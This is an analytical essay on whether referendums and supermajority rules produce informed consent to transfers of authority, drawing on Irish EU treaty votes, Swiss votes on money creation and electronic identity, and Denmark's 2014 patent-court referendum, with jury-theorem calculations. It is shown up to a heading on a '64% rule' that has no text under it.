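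Elkink and colleagues found that views on Europe influenced the vote much more than views on the government. Dissatisfaction with the government made a No vote somewhat more likely, but believing that EU membership was good for Ireland had a far stronger effect in favour of Yes. Thinking that a Yes would improve the country's economic prospects also strongly predicted a Yes vote. People's own finances had no discernible effect, which counts against the idea that people in financial trouble voted Yes in a panic.

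The finding about economic prospects needs some caution because interviewers asked seven weeks after the referendum whether the Yes vote had improved prospects, and people who had voted Yes had an obvious reason to think it had. Explaining who voted Yes in 2009 is also different from explaining why so many more people did so than in 2008. Other accounts of the reversal put more weight on the guarantees, a better Yes campaign and a better-informed electorate.

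Polls taken between the two votes give a rough idea of when opinion shifted. RED C put the Yes side at 62% in late January 2009, excluding undecided voters, and at 67% a week before the vote, according to An Phoblacht, the newspaper of Sinn Féin, the only party in parliament that campaigned for a No. So about three quarters of the swing had happened by late January, before the legal text of the guarantees existed and long before the campaign. The economic crisis is the obvious explanation, but the guarantees had been promised a month earlier and could have contributed. The campaign probably did more to keep Yes voters than to win new ones. In 2008, a Yes lead had disappeared as the vote approached.

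### Second thoughts, or asking until the answer is yes?

Supporters of the repeat votes say voters changed their minds because they were better informed. Critics say the government kept asking until it got a yes. Elkink and colleagues describe the politics much as the critics do. In their account, when a small state votes no, other governments press it to vote again, with concessions small enough that no other country has to ratify the treaty again. Denmark had already been through this with the Maastricht Treaty in 1993.

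The procedure is lopsided, because no Irish government has held a second vote on a treaty that voters approved. If each vote were a coin toss, a government that could repeat a No once but never had to repeat a Yes would win three times out of four. But chance can't explain why the Yes vote rose by 17 points on Nice and more than 20 on Lisbon between the first and second votes.

Turnout rose in both repeat votes, whereas it should have fallen if the government had merely worn people down. There is some sign of weariness among No voters on Lisbon. RED C's managing director estimated in early 2009 that 20% to 25% of the 2008 No voters might not vote again, and the No side did lose about 268,000 votes. But the Yes side gained about 462,000. Even if every lost No voter had switched to Yes, nearly 200,000 Yes votes must have come from people who hadn't voted in 2008.

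The evidence that voters reconsidered the treaty itself is fairly strong for Nice. Fewer No voters cited a lack of knowledge in 2002 than in 2001, and voters found almost every source of information more helpful. Hennessy's *Grounds for hope but none for complacency in survey* reports from Sinnott's study of the second vote that people had learned a lot about the treaty, though their knowledge of the EU remained patchy. *'Second-order' versus 'issue-voting' effects in EU referendums* finds that attitudes to Europe explained both votes better than the government's popularity did, especially in 2002. Opinions on enlargement, the purpose of the treaty, also predicted votes much better in 2002 than in 2001.

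The No side got about as many votes in 2002 as in 2001. Either the same people voted No again, with better reasons, or informed opponents replaced uninformed ones who abstained or switched to Yes. None of these surveys followed the same people from one vote to the next, so it is impossible to tell which happened.

The evidence is much weaker for Lisbon. A larger share of the electorate voted Yes in the second referendum, but the economy had changed more than the treaty, and no usable measure shows that voters understood the text better. That doesn't necessarily invalidate their consent. Voters in a crisis may reasonably value EU membership more, just as a patient whose condition worsens may reasonably accept a treatment she had refused.

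Those who voted No to the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 have a stronger grievance than critics usually acknowledge. In the Eurobarometer survey, 76% of them thought a No vote would let the government renegotiate exceptions for Ireland, compared with 38% of Yes voters. The No vote blocked the treaty for 16 months and secured a Commissioner and some binding reassurances, but Ireland then voted again on the same text.

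### The Referendum Commission

After the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that the government couldn't spend public money on promoting one side of a referendum, Ireland needed a neutral body to explain what people were voting on. The Referendum Act 1998 gave the job to a Referendum Commission, which ministers set up afresh for each vote. On 6 March 2008, 14 weeks before the first Lisbon vote, the minister responsible set up a commission with a chairman nominated by the Chief Justice, according to the Referendum Commission's report on that vote.

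At first the Commission had to explain the proposal and set out the arguments on both sides. A 2001 law, passed after the Nice defeat, removed the duty to present the arguments and left the Commission to explain the proposal and encourage people to vote.

In 2001 only 30% of voters found the Commission's material valuable, about the same as for the leaflets of the Yes and No campaigns. Sinnott thinks this is worse than it sounds, because neutral material should appeal to both sides. He found no effect on turnout or on how people voted, though a neutral body shouldn't sway votes anyway. The share who found the material valuable rose to 45% for the 2002 vote and fell back to 31% in 2008. Voters also found television, radio and newspapers more helpful in 2002, so the higher rating may reflect the livelier campaign as much as the Commission's work.

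Both times, people's usual sources helped them most: the news, and conversations with family, friends and colleagues. A guide in the post is unlikely to help as much, and a temporary body has little time to learn what confuses people. By the 2009 vote, the Referendum Commission could build on a year of debate. It used voter research to plan its campaign, expected people to know more than in 2008, and hired the postal service to distribute its guide nationally, according to its *Report on the Referendum on the Lisbon Treaty 2009*.

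The most damaging beliefs in 2008 were about things the treaty didn't contain, such as conscription, and these are harder to deal with. An accurate summary of a treaty wouldn't normally mention conscription. To correct the rumour, a neutral body has to contradict one side in the middle of a campaign, and that side will then say the body isn't neutral.

Sinnott advised the parliamentary committee to educate people about the EU over years and to allow longer campaigns. He admitted that people might be bored, but said they would at least be informed. Ireland adopted part of the idea in 2023, when a permanent Electoral Commission took over the work of the temporary commissions.

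### The patent court vote that didn't happen

On 8 March 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments that nearly all the main parties supported. One would have extended the constitution's concept of the family to "durable relationships" outside marriage, and 67.7% voted against it. The other would have replaced a passage about women's duties in the home with one about care within families, and 73.9% voted against it. Turnout was 44%. Neither amendment would have transferred authority, but their defeat ended the government's plan for a referendum on a measure that would have.

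Ireland has signed the agreement on the European patent court that Danes approved in 2014, but can't ratify it without a referendum. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Renewed interest in Irish UPC referendum welcomed* that this is because the court would take over judicial power from Irish courts. The government planned to hold the vote on 7 June 2024, alongside local and European elections, but postponed it that April.

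Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, said that many people were unfamiliar with the court and that the election campaigns might "crowd out a debate" on it, according to Irish Legal News' *Unified Patent Court referendum postponed*. Both points are reasonable, but the government already knew about the elections when it chose the date in January, and very few people can have been familiar with the court then either. The difference was that voters had since rejected two proposals they found unclear or unconvincing.

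In March 2025 Burke's department began asking business groups, unions and state agencies what they were doing to help the public understand the court, and when a vote should be held. The American Chamber of Commerce Ireland, which represents US companies, replied that an informed discussion was "of the utmost importance" and that it would hold a webinar. The Irish Times reported that it hadn't held one by August. In the chamber's 2024 survey of its members, 41% supported joining the court and 58% were neutral. Some of those companies may own no patents, but if most members of a business lobby have no opinion on a patent court, it is hard to expect the general public to have one.

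That August Malcolm Byrne, a member of parliament, called for a referendum before the following summer. The bill was still waiting for its final stages in the upper house, and the department said that the government remained committed to a vote but that the timing was "under consideration". By then 18 other EU countries had joined the court. The constitutional requirement had kept Ireland out even though no referendum had been held, because a government that expects confused voters to say no can avoid holding the vote.

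## What does Switzerland's long practice show about technical questions?

Ireland's government could delay a vote on the patent court for years by not setting a date. A Swiss government can't delay a vote on a law this way, because 50,000 citizens, less than 1% of the electorate, can force one by signing a demand within 100 days of the law's publication. Swiss voters have therefore decided many questions that other countries leave to parliaments and officials, including who may create money and who may issue a digital identity card.

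### What surrounds a Swiss vote

The Swiss hold federal votes up to four times a year, often on two or three questions at once. A few weeks before each vote, every voter receives a booklet with the ballot papers. It contains the text of each proposal, an explanation, the recommendation of the government and parliament, and the opponents' case. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2025* (2025) reports on one of the surveys that follow each federal ballot. In it, 87% of voters said they had used the booklet, 82% said they had read newspaper articles and 71% said they had watched television programmes about the vote. People probably exaggerate how much they read, but Irish voters were much less enthusiastic about their Referendum Commission's leaflets.

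Citizens who want to change the constitution need 100,000 signatures within 18 months. Their initiative must keep to one subject, and parliament checks this before the vote. Parliament can also make a counter-proposal, either a rival constitutional text on the same ballot or an ordinary law that takes effect if the initiative fails or its sponsors withdraw it. Since 1987 voters have been able to approve both an initiative and a rival text, and to say which they prefer if both pass. Where there is a rival text, people who want reform but dislike the campaigners' version can vote for it instead.

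A Swiss initiative usually reaches the ballot years after its sponsors start collecting signatures. Even a referendum on an ordinary law leaves months for debate. Voters decided on the digital identity law, for example, nine months after parliament passed it in December 2024.

### How the threat of a vote changes laws

Opponents have forced a referendum on fewer than one in ten of the Swiss laws they could have challenged, but the possibility of a vote also affects the rest.

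The political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the optional referendum had turned Swiss lawmaking into a negotiation, because opponents can collect signatures to force a vote on a bill. Suppose a parliamentary majority values its preferred bill at ten and a compromise at seven. If opponents are certain to force a vote on the preferred bill, and it has a 40% chance of surviving, its expected value is only four. The majority does better to offer the compromise, as long as the opponents accept it and don't collect signatures. The government consults parties, cantons and associations on important bills before parliament sees them, partly to find out who might force a vote.

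This gives citizens some influence over technical laws without requiring them to study any. But the influence goes mainly to groups that can collect 50,000 signatures quickly, and their members may want something quite different from other voters. Bargaining can also make a law harder to understand, since each exception added to placate one group has to be explained to voters if another group forces a vote.

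### Four votes on who should hold a power

The four votes below all concerned who should hold a technical power. Switzerland's 20 full cantons and six half-cantons together have 23 cantonal votes.

| Vote | Who would have gained the power | Yes | Turnout | Cantonal votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area, 1992 | European bodies, over market rules | 49.7% | 78.7% | 7 |
| Sovereign money, 2018 | The central bank, over all money creation | 24.3% | about 34% | 0 |
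| Electronic identity, 2021 | Private firms, over issuing identities | 35.6% | 51.3% | 0 |
| Electronic identity, 2025 | The state, over issuing identities | 50.4% | 49.6% | 7.5 |

The European Economic Area extends the European single market to countries outside the European Union. Joining would have meant adopting more than a thousand European laws, and later ones too, with little say in drafting them. The government had applied to join the European Community a few months before the vote, which let opponents present the agreement as a first step towards full membership. Turnout was the highest since 1947, and the No side won by about 24,000 votes.

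In the survey after the vote, No voters talked mainly about independence and immigration, while Yes voters worried about the economy and isolation. These answers suggest that people understood what kind of choice they were making, but they don't show how many knew who would write the market's rules or settle disputes. The cantons voted very differently, with almost four in five voters saying yes in Geneva and only about one in four in Uri. Voters in both had much the same official information, so ignorance probably doesn't explain most of that gap.

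The sovereign money initiative was probably the most technical of the four proposals. Commercial banks create most of the money people use by crediting borrowers' accounts when they make loans. The initiative would have allowed only the Swiss National Bank to create money. Its supporters hoped this would make deposits safer and prevent credit booms. The central bank didn't want the additional power and called the plan an unnecessary and dangerous experiment.

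Three quarters of voters rejected the proposal. Many found it difficult, and those who voted no did so mainly because they thought the existing system worked and the change was too risky. That looks like status quo bias, but it would also be a sensible response to an untested monetary system that the institution meant to run it had warned against. Only about a quarter of the electorate voted no, but that was enough to block the proposal.

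### Did voters judge the technology or who controlled it?

The two votes on electronic identity come closest to an experiment on this question, because voters considered much the same service with a different institution in charge. Under the 2021 law, the state would have checked people's identities and private firms would have issued the electronic IDs. Voters rejected the law, and according to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss federal votes, both sides interpreted the result as distrust of private issuers rather than opposition to electronic identity itself.

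Three days after the vote, members of parliament from all political camps submitted motions for a state-issued identity, according to Swissinfo. Erik Schönenberger of Digital Society, a group that had campaigned against the 2021 law, called the process that followed "exemplary". The new law made the state the only issuer and kept people's data on their devices instead of in a central database. Voters narrowly approved it in September 2025.

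*VOX-Analyse März 2021* (2021), gfs.bern's survey of 3,070 eligible voters, largely supports that reading of the earlier vote. Most voters had little trust in private issuers, and only 17% of this group voted yes, compared with at least 80% of those who trusted private issuers. Among all voters, 68% agreed that the authorities should issue the electronic identity themselves, as did 54% of those who voted for the law. Only 8% of No voters gave general scepticism about digitalisation as a reason.

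Heise's *Switzerland* cites a survey in which 87% of respondents favoured a digital identity and most wanted the state to issue it, so the 2025 law should have won easily if control had been the only objection. The two post-vote surveys show who changed their minds. The table gives the percentage voting yes, with each party's advice in brackets.

| Group | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks digitalisation makes life simpler | 56 | 85 |
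| Mixed view of digitalisation | 32 | 57 |
| Thinks digitalisation causes social problems | 15 | 15 |
| University graduates | 32 | 67 |
| People whose highest qualification is an apprenticeship | 38 | 38 |
| Greens (no, then yes) | 14 | 67 |
| Social Democrats (no, then yes) | 18 | 69 |
| Green Liberals (no, then yes) | 43 | 79 |
| Liberals (yes both times) | 50 | 62 |
| Centre (yes both times) | 49 | 53 |
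| Swiss People's Party (yes, then no) | 46 | 24 |

Support rose by 25 to 29 points among people who liked digitalisation or had mixed feelings about it. Support did not change among those who thought digitalisation caused social problems. So voters seem to have judged both the technology and who would run it. The choice of operator mattered a great deal to people open to the technology, while most of those who disliked the technology rejected it whoever was in charge.

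The share of such sceptics also rose, from 24% of the voters who answered this question in 2021 to 31% in 2025 (unweighted). If it had stayed the same, the 2025 law would have won about four or five percentage points more. This estimate is rough because the interviewers asked about digitalisation after the vote, and people who had just rejected an electronic identity may have become more willing to criticise digital life in general.

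Two thirds of No voters in 2025 agreed that a state solution was better than dependence on technology companies. But 77% of them also thought a state-run identity carried risks of abuse and surveillance, compared with 25% of Yes voters. Among voters with the most trust in the federal data protection commissioner, who supervises how the authorities handle personal data, 79% voted yes, compared with 16% of those with the least trust. Some people had evidently replaced a worry about companies with a worry about the state, although only 4% of No voters mentioned distrust of the state when interviewers simply asked for their reasons.

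A rival explanation is that voters simply followed their parties' advice. Support rose by 36 to 53 points among followers of the three parties that switched from no to yes, and fell by 22 points among followers of the People's Party, which switched the other way. Where the advice stayed the same, support rose by only 4 to 12 points.

That explanation is incomplete, because in 2021 the Liberals, the Centre and the People's Party all recommended a yes and barely half of their own supporters followed. The parties on the left also changed their advice because the later law gave them what they had asked for. If their voters relied on that advice, it led them to a law that met the main objection of 2021, which is roughly how cues are supposed to work.

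The comparison has two other weaknesses. Parliament changed where the data would be stored as well as who would issue the identity, so part of the rise could reflect better privacy. The 2025 ballot also included a proposal to abolish a tax on homeowners, which changed who voted. Turnout was 64% among homeowners and 39% among tenants, a wider gap than in other recent votes. Swissinfo argues that the promise of lower taxes brought out older, rural voters who distrusted the electronic identity and nearly defeated it. In Swissinfo's *E-ID vote*, Lukas Golder, a political scientist who co-directs gfs.bern, also points to high rural turnout. If they are right, the same law might have passed comfortably without the tax proposal on the ballot.

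Only 19% of voters called the state-run version rather difficult in 2025, compared with a third for the 2021 proposal and 39% for the 2025 property tax reform. These answers measure confidence more than knowledge, but it makes sense that people find it easier to judge who should hold a power than how a tax interacts with mortgage deductions. In 2021, 77% of voters voted in line with their own views on the main arguments, but this figure, like the Swiss studies of consistent voting, doesn't show whether those views were accurate.

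### When the official information is wrong

The Swiss system relies heavily on its official booklet, so an error in it can do a lot of damage. Swissinfo notes that complaints about one-sided official brochures often end up in court.

In February 2016, voters narrowly rejected an initiative to end the "marriage penalty", under which some married couples pay more federal tax than unmarried couples with the same income. The government's voter booklet said that the penalty affected about 80,000 two-earner couples. In 2018 the government admitted that officials had left out couples with children and that the correct number was about 454,000. The Federal Supreme Court annulled the result in April 2019, the first time it had annulled a nationwide vote since the modern Swiss state began in 1848.

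The initiative had won most of the cantons and lost the popular vote by about 55,000 votes out of 3.3 million, so it would have passed if 1% of voters had switched from no to yes. Nobody can show that the correct figure would have changed the result. More affected couples would have meant a more expensive reform, and some people may have voted no because they thought it would cost too much. But the number of people a tax harms clearly matters in a vote on abolishing it.

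Annulment cancelled the rejection but didn't put the tax reform into effect, and no court could find out how the voters of 2016 would have decided with the right figure. By 2019 the electorate had changed and some couples had paid the tax for another three years. No second vote followed, because the initiative's sponsors withdrew it in 2020. One reason was that its text also defined marriage as a union between a man and a woman, which had put off voters who agreed with them about tax. Annulment gave them a chance to drop that wording and start again.

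It was also an easy case, because voters had rejected the proposal and there was nothing to undo. In 2008 voters approved a corporate tax reform by about one percentage point, after official information badly understated how much revenue it might cost. The court criticised that information in 2011 but let the result stand, because companies had already arranged their affairs under the new law. Annulment is therefore a weak remedy for a transfer of authority. Once a new court has decided cases or a central bank has issued money, many people depend on what it has done, and judges will hesitate to cancel the vote that created it.

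Annulling a vote can't help much when officials describe a proposal accurately but voters can't follow it. In February 2017, 59% of voters rejected another corporate tax reform, on a turnout of about 47%. It would have abolished special low taxes for multinational companies and replaced them with new deductions, including for income from patents and for interest that a company had never paid. After the vote, people complained that the reform was too complex. The booklet couldn't list the cost for every canton and municipality, because that depended on tax rates they had yet to set.

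Parliament removed or limited some of the disputed deductions and added about two billion francs a year for state pensions. In May 2019, two thirds of voters approved the new package. Many people may have voted yes for the pensions, so it is hard to call this a better-informed decision about corporate tax. An initiative must keep to one subject, but that rule binds parliament much more loosely when it writes ordinary laws, so parliament could combine two questions in a way that campaigners could not.

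### Who has to approve the new EU agreements?

Switzerland's next big transfer of authority is a package of agreements with the European Union, often called Bilaterals III. It would keep Swiss access to parts of the single market and add agreements on electricity, food safety and health. In return, Switzerland would generally adopt new EU rules in the areas covered. An arbitration panel would settle disputes, but it would have to consult the EU's Court of Justice when a case depended on the meaning of EU law.

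The Swiss dispute is partly about which majority the package needs. The constitution requires a double majority of voters and cantons for joining a "supranational community", such as the EU. Other important treaties normally face only an optional referendum, in which a majority of voters is enough. The government proposed an optional referendum. Supporters of a double majority argue that continuing to adopt EU law is important enough to count as a constitutional change. They also point out that the authorities put membership of the European Economic Area to both voters and cantons in 1992.

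On 30 September 2026 the Council of States, parliament's upper house, voted for a mandatory referendum with a double majority and approved two ways of involving the cantons. Ignazio Cassis, the foreign minister, warned that this would create a precedent, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Bilaterali III, serve la doppia maggioranza* (2026).

The National Council, the lower house, has received conflicting advice from its committees. One wants a double majority for the part of the package that stabilises existing relations with the EU (Meier, *Nationalratskommission will Volks- und Ständemehr für Bilaterale III*, 2026). The foreign affairs committee, which leads on the package, opposes a double majority (*Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket*, 2026). As of 5 December 2026 the full house had not decided, so the required majority was still unknown.

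The choice could easily decide the outcome. *Neue Zahlen zu den Bilateralen III* (Kleinschmidt, 2026) reports calculations that the package would need nearly 58% of the national vote to win most cantons as well. *59-Prozent-Schock für die Euroturbos* (Rafi, 2026) reports that an unpublished analysis by the business federation Economiesuisse put the figure at 59%. Economiesuisse supports the agreements and would rather avoid the requirement to win most cantons, but its estimate is close to the other one.

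These figures apply only to this proposal, because the effect of requiring a double majority depends on where the opponents live. In March 2021 a trade agreement with Indonesia got less than 52% of the vote but carried 17.5 of the 23 cantonal votes, since its opponents were mainly on the left, which is strongest in the cities. The 2025 identity law got 50.4% but carried only 7.5 cantonal votes, because its opponents were rural. It passed because an ordinary law needs only a majority of voters, but as a constitutional amendment it would have failed. Opposition to closer ties with the EU is also strong in small rural cantons, which have the same cantonal vote as Zurich.

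Both sides can give respectable constitutional reasons, but politicians are choosing the rule after reading the treaty and seeing estimates of how each rule would affect its chances. The losing side will therefore find it hard to regard the rule as neutral. A double majority would protect the cantons, but it wouldn't make voters' consent more informed, because they would receive the same explanation and vote on the same text under either rule.

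### What other countries could copy

Other countries could easily adopt some of these practices. Any government can send voters a booklet with a section by the proposal's opponents, let parliament put a rival text on the ballot, and give a court the power to annul a result. It can also pay for a proper survey after every vote, as the Swiss federal chancellery does. Parliament learned from the 2021 survey that voters objected mainly to private issuers and weak data protection, both of which it could fix.

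A country can't quickly acquire Switzerland's habit of voting in referendums. Among Swiss people who didn't vote in September 2025, 11% said the questions were too complicated, 13% said they couldn't decide, and 34% said they forgot. A far larger share of Irish non-voters blamed a lack of information or understanding after the first vote on the Treaty of Nice. The survey questions and the proposals differed too much for an exact comparison, but regular practice presumably helps. Voters who get one referendum a decade may also use it to punish the government.

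The identity votes also went well because the Swiss parliament could change the law without asking anyone abroad, which is often impossible with a treaty. When voters objected to private issuers, parliament rewrote the law, and the next vote was on a different text. After voters rejected joining the European Economic Area, Switzerland had to negotiate with the EU for years, and the first set of replacement agreements took effect only in 2002. Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty and then voted again on the same text. A parliament that wants a no to lead to a better proposal should therefore ask voters about the main question, such as who will hold the power and who will supervise it, before its negotiators settle the text with other governments.

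## Does requiring a supermajority make a decision better informed, or only harder to reach?

Denmark's parliament could have joined the European patent court without a referendum if 150 of its 179 members had agreed. About 80% supported the court, just short of that threshold. A threshold adds no information of its own, although defenders of high thresholds say that a decision with so much agreement behind it is more likely to be right, or at least fairer to those who disagree. At best, a threshold changes how hard a government works to persuade people, and at worst it leads the government to look for a way around the rule.

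### What the court does

Before the reform, a firm with a European patent had to validate it in every country where it wanted protection and defend it separately in each country's courts. Courts in one country could uphold a patent that courts in another struck down. The new court's rulings on whether such a patent is valid or has been infringed apply in all the participating countries. The reform also created a "unitary" patent that covers those countries automatically. According to the Danish business ministry's *Redegørelse om patentreformen* (2014), the European Commission expected the cost of protection in 25 countries to fall from about 240,000 kroner to 35,000, before lawyers' fees.

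Denmark's constitution gives judicial power to the courts. The Justice Ministry concluded that joining the new court would transfer part of that power, because its rulings would bind people and firms in Denmark directly. Even in the court's Danish branch, one Danish judge would sit with two foreign ones, and the losing side could appeal only to the court's own appeal judges.

Section 20 of Denmark's constitution covers transfers of this kind and requires approval by five sixths of all members of the Folketing (*The Constitutional Act of Denmark*, official translation, Folketing, 2013). An absence therefore has the same effect as a no vote, and 30 members can keep a bill from reaching the threshold. If the bill wins only an ordinary majority, the government can drop it instead of holding a referendum.

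### Two parties and a price

The right-wing Danish People's Party and the left-wing Red-Green Alliance opposed the court. Together they had slightly more than 30 seats, but neither had enough alone.

The Red-Green Alliance feared patents on software and human genes, and more lawsuits against small firms, while the Danish People's Party wanted only Danish judges to be able to cancel patent protection in Denmark. But the People's Party leader, Kristian Thulesen Dahl, offered to vote for the patent court in exchange for a referendum on the EU's banking union or limits on welfare for foreigners. He was "very worried" about the court but interested in "getting something that means more to us", according to The Copenhagen Post's *Deal with eurosceptics could stave off EU patent referendum*.

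The Copenhagen Post reported that Prime Minister Helle Thorning-Schmidt let the party's deadline for opening talks pass, but Wolters Kluwer's *Danes forced to have have referendum on UPC* says the government appears to have negotiated without reaching a deal. Either way, the government had to hold a referendum it had hoped to avoid. The Copenhagen Post's *Anti-EU parties call for referendums to brake integration* explains that the government feared losing, because voters were much less keen on the EU than their representatives.

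In Folketinget's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål 131* (2014), the minister pointed out that the Danish People's Party had earlier supported the government's negotiating mandate for the court. Parliament had also transferred powers over patents in 1989, 1992 and 2006, each time with a five-sixths majority and without a referendum. Folketingstidende's *81. møde* (2014), the official record, shows Jakob Ellemann-Jensen of the liberal party Venstre telling parliament that both opposing parties had voted for the 2006 transfer. Danes got a vote in 2014 mainly because those two parties had changed their position, and one of them would have changed it back in return for concessions, although a court with direct power over Danish firms may well be a more serious matter than the earlier agreements.

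Ellemann-Jensen called the bill a technicality and thought referendums should be for large questions of principle. Pernille Skipper of the Red-Green Alliance replied that the bill was highly political because it affected who could own knowledge. Both descriptions seem fair, which is a problem for any rule that reserves popular votes for important transfers.

### What the referendum added

The government had consulted 121 organisations before it introduced the bill, so the relevant experts gave their views without a referendum. Without the campaign, ordinary voters wouldn't have had a short leaflet in plain language, a telephone helpline or a public debate.

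The Erhvervs- og Vækstministeriet leaflet *25. maj skal du stemme om store og små idéers fremtid* clearly explained what a yes and a no would mean. It also said that businesses and unions broadly supported the reform but, unlike a Swiss voting booklet, left out the opponents' case.

That omission mattered most for what firms could patent. The leaflet assured voters that the reform would not change the rules. Bjerke (2014), in *Patenter uden demokratisk kontrol*, argued that the rules matter less than who interprets them. The European Patent Convention excludes computer programs "as such", but the European Patent Office, which earns money from the patents it grants, had gradually narrowed that exclusion. Bjerke, a board member of an IT policy association, described how English patent judges came to accept the office's interpretation within a few years. He expected the new court to do the same,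 with no Danish judge or politician able to correct it.

The text would stay the same, as the government said, but Bjerke was right that the power to interpret it would move. His prediction about the judges was more speculative, since it relied on the record of one country's courts. But people were voting on that transfer of power, and someone who read only the leaflet could easily have missed it.

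Polls before the referendum measured how people intended to vote, which only indirectly indicates what they knew. The Copenhagen Post's *Majority supports joining EU patent court* reports a poll with 54% for the court, 20% against and 26% undecided. European Sources Online's *Denmark bundles patent court referendum with 2014 EU election* (2013) reports a Gallup poll from March 2014, two months before the vote, that found almost 50% in favour and 31% undecided.

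On 25 May, 62.5% voted yes on a turnout of 55.9%. If everyone with an opinion had kept it and all the undecided had voted, roughly three in five of the undecided would have chosen no, as status quo bias would predict. Many of them surely stayed at home, so this is only a rough guide. Danmarks Statistik counted 77,722 blank ballots, 3.4% of the total. The European Parliament election was on the same day, and some people who came to vote in it probably didn't feel able to answer the referendum question.

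The yes side won in all 92 electoral districts, so a Swiss-style double majority would not have changed the result. But yes voters made up only 33.6% of the electorate, and sources disagree about whether they needed to reach a minimum share. Democracy International's *Denmark to join Unified Patent Court* says that 30% of the electorate had to approve the bill. IFES, an organisation that supports elections, describes the 30% as a threshold for rejection, and section 42 of the Danish constitution confirms that a no majority must reach 30% of the electorate to reject a bill.

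The no side reached 20.2% of the electorate. At that turnout it would have needed nearly 56% of the valid votes to win, so the bill would have passed even if 54% had voted against it. Danish rules therefore make a transfer very hard to approve in parliament, where the support of 80% of members was not enough, and rather easy to approve in a referendum, where 62.5% of voters was more than enough.

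The arrangement's main merit is that it exposed a real disagreement. Opposition was about twice as common among voters as among their representatives. Without section 20, an ordinary majority would have settled the matter and the disagreement would have stayed hidden.

Voters also approved the court before its fees and rules of procedure existed. The government expected it to open in 2015, but it opened in June 2023. The leaflet promised branches in London and Munich, but Britain withdrew after leaving the EU, and Milan replaced London. Neither parliament's threshold nor the referendum could have revealed these changes in advance.

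### What a higher threshold does to mistakes

Condorcet's jury theorem, which describes how often a majority of independent voters is right, can also separate the effect of a threshold from the politics around it. Let *p* be each voter's chance of correctly judging whether a proposal is good or bad for everybody.

If a proposal needs *k* votes out of *n*, a good one passes with probability Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), adding up the terms from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*. For a bad proposal, *p* and 1 − *p* change places. With 101 voters, a good proposal passes this often:

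| Each voter's chance of being right | Simple majority (51 votes) | Two thirds (68 votes) | Five sixths (85 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | 0.8% | almost never |
| 75% | over 99.9% | 97% | 2% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

When each voter is right 55% of the time, a simple majority approves 16% of bad proposals. A two-thirds rule cuts that to about one in 200,000, but only by rejecting nearly every proposal, including good ones.

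A two-thirds rule does little harm when voters are well informed, but a simple majority would already have been right almost every time. Adding more poorly informed voters doesn't help a good proposal pass, because its support settles at about 55%, below the required two thirds.

Some people would accept many missed opportunities to avoid one bad transfer. Suppose 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, and good and bad proposals are equally common. A two-thirds rule then beats a simple majority only if approving a bad proposal does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a good one. At six times the harm, two thirds is still far too strict, since the best threshold is 55 votes. The two-thirds threshold of 68 votes is best only if approving a bad proposal is more than about 750 times as harmful.

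A very lopsided vote is strong evidence that independent voters are right, but 85 votes out of 101 are equally good evidence whether the rule required 85 or 51. A government that wants to know how confident people are can look at the margin.

The case for a high threshold is much stronger if voters lean towards yes regardless of a proposal's merits. Suppose each voter has a 70% chance of supporting a good proposal and a 55% chance of supporting a bad one. A simple majority rule then approves bad proposals 84% of the time. A two-thirds rule approves them less than 1% of the time and still passes about three quarters of the good ones.

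Legislators may well lean towards approving a transfer when most of the organisations that answer a consultation would benefit from it. The Swiss studies of complex proposals found that confused voters often lean towards rejection. This difference would be a reason to set a higher threshold for parliament than for the public, as Denmark does.

### When 150 votes are five opinions

Members of parliament hardly ever judge a treaty independently. Denmark's constitution binds Danish members only to their own consciences, yet in April 2014 all 90 votes for the court came from six parties and all 21 votes against it came from the other two.

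If 179 members each had a 55% chance of being right and decided independently, a simple majority would be right 91% of the time. If they belonged to five equally large parties and followed their leaders, a simple majority would be right only 59% of the time, because the vote would reflect only five judgements. Requiring all five leaders to agree would let through 5% of good proposals and just under 2% of bad ones. The 150 or more votes in favour would therefore be rather weak evidence that a proposal was good, even though they would look like overwhelming agreement.

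Leaders presumably know more than the average member. If five leaders judged independently and were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right 94% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of the 179 independent members. Specialisation is a good reason for party discipline. But leaders who rely on the same ministry's report and the same business groups aren't independent either, so they may be making fewer than five independent judgements.

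The theorem also assumes that everyone is trying to answer the same question. Thulesen Dahl's offer had little to do with whether the patent court was a good idea, and a party that says no to get a concession on welfare provides no information about the court's merits.

A high threshold can change how the government behaves before the vote. Ellemann-Jensen praised Liberal Alliance, a small party, for starting out sceptical and letting good arguments persuade it. He was on the winning side of that argument, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his account is plausible. The government could have passed an ordinary bill without Liberal Alliance, but it needed the party's votes to reach five sixths, so it had a reason to answer the party's doubts. It also had a reason to offer unrelated favours in exchange for votes, and nothing in section 20 favours persuasion over such deals.

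### Why unanimity can make things worse

Requiring everyone's agreement can be less cautious than setting a lower threshold. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed why in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who realizes this may conclude that the other eleven must have seen evidence of guilt, and vote to convict despite her own doubts. If every juror reasons this way, they can unanimously convict someone whom many of them privately believed innocent.

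Requiring unanimity can lead a group to approve more bad proposals and reject more good ones than requiring a simple majority. Suppose twelve people vote on a proposal, each with private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and all think both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If they all followed their own evidence, they would unanimously approve a bad proposal about once in two million cases. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, however, people whose evidence points to no still vote yes about 82% of the time when unanimity is required. The group then approves 21% of bad proposals and rejects 48% of good ones. If seven votes were enough, it would approve 4% of the bad ones and reject 12% of the good ones.

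In the model, only unanimity fails this way. Under any fixed threshold below 100%, both kinds of mistake disappear as the group grows, because strategic voters adjust to the threshold. Peter Coughlan pointed out in 2000 that jurors who want the same outcome can tell one another what they think before they vote, which removes most of the problem. Legislators also talk to one another, but they don't all want the same outcome and have reasons to hide their doubts.

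If members adjust their votes to the rule, a two-thirds threshold would no longer block nearly every good proposal, as it did in the earlier calculation. But the additional proposals would pass because some members voted yes against their own judgement, so it would be even harder to read the result as informed agreement.

### The 64% rule

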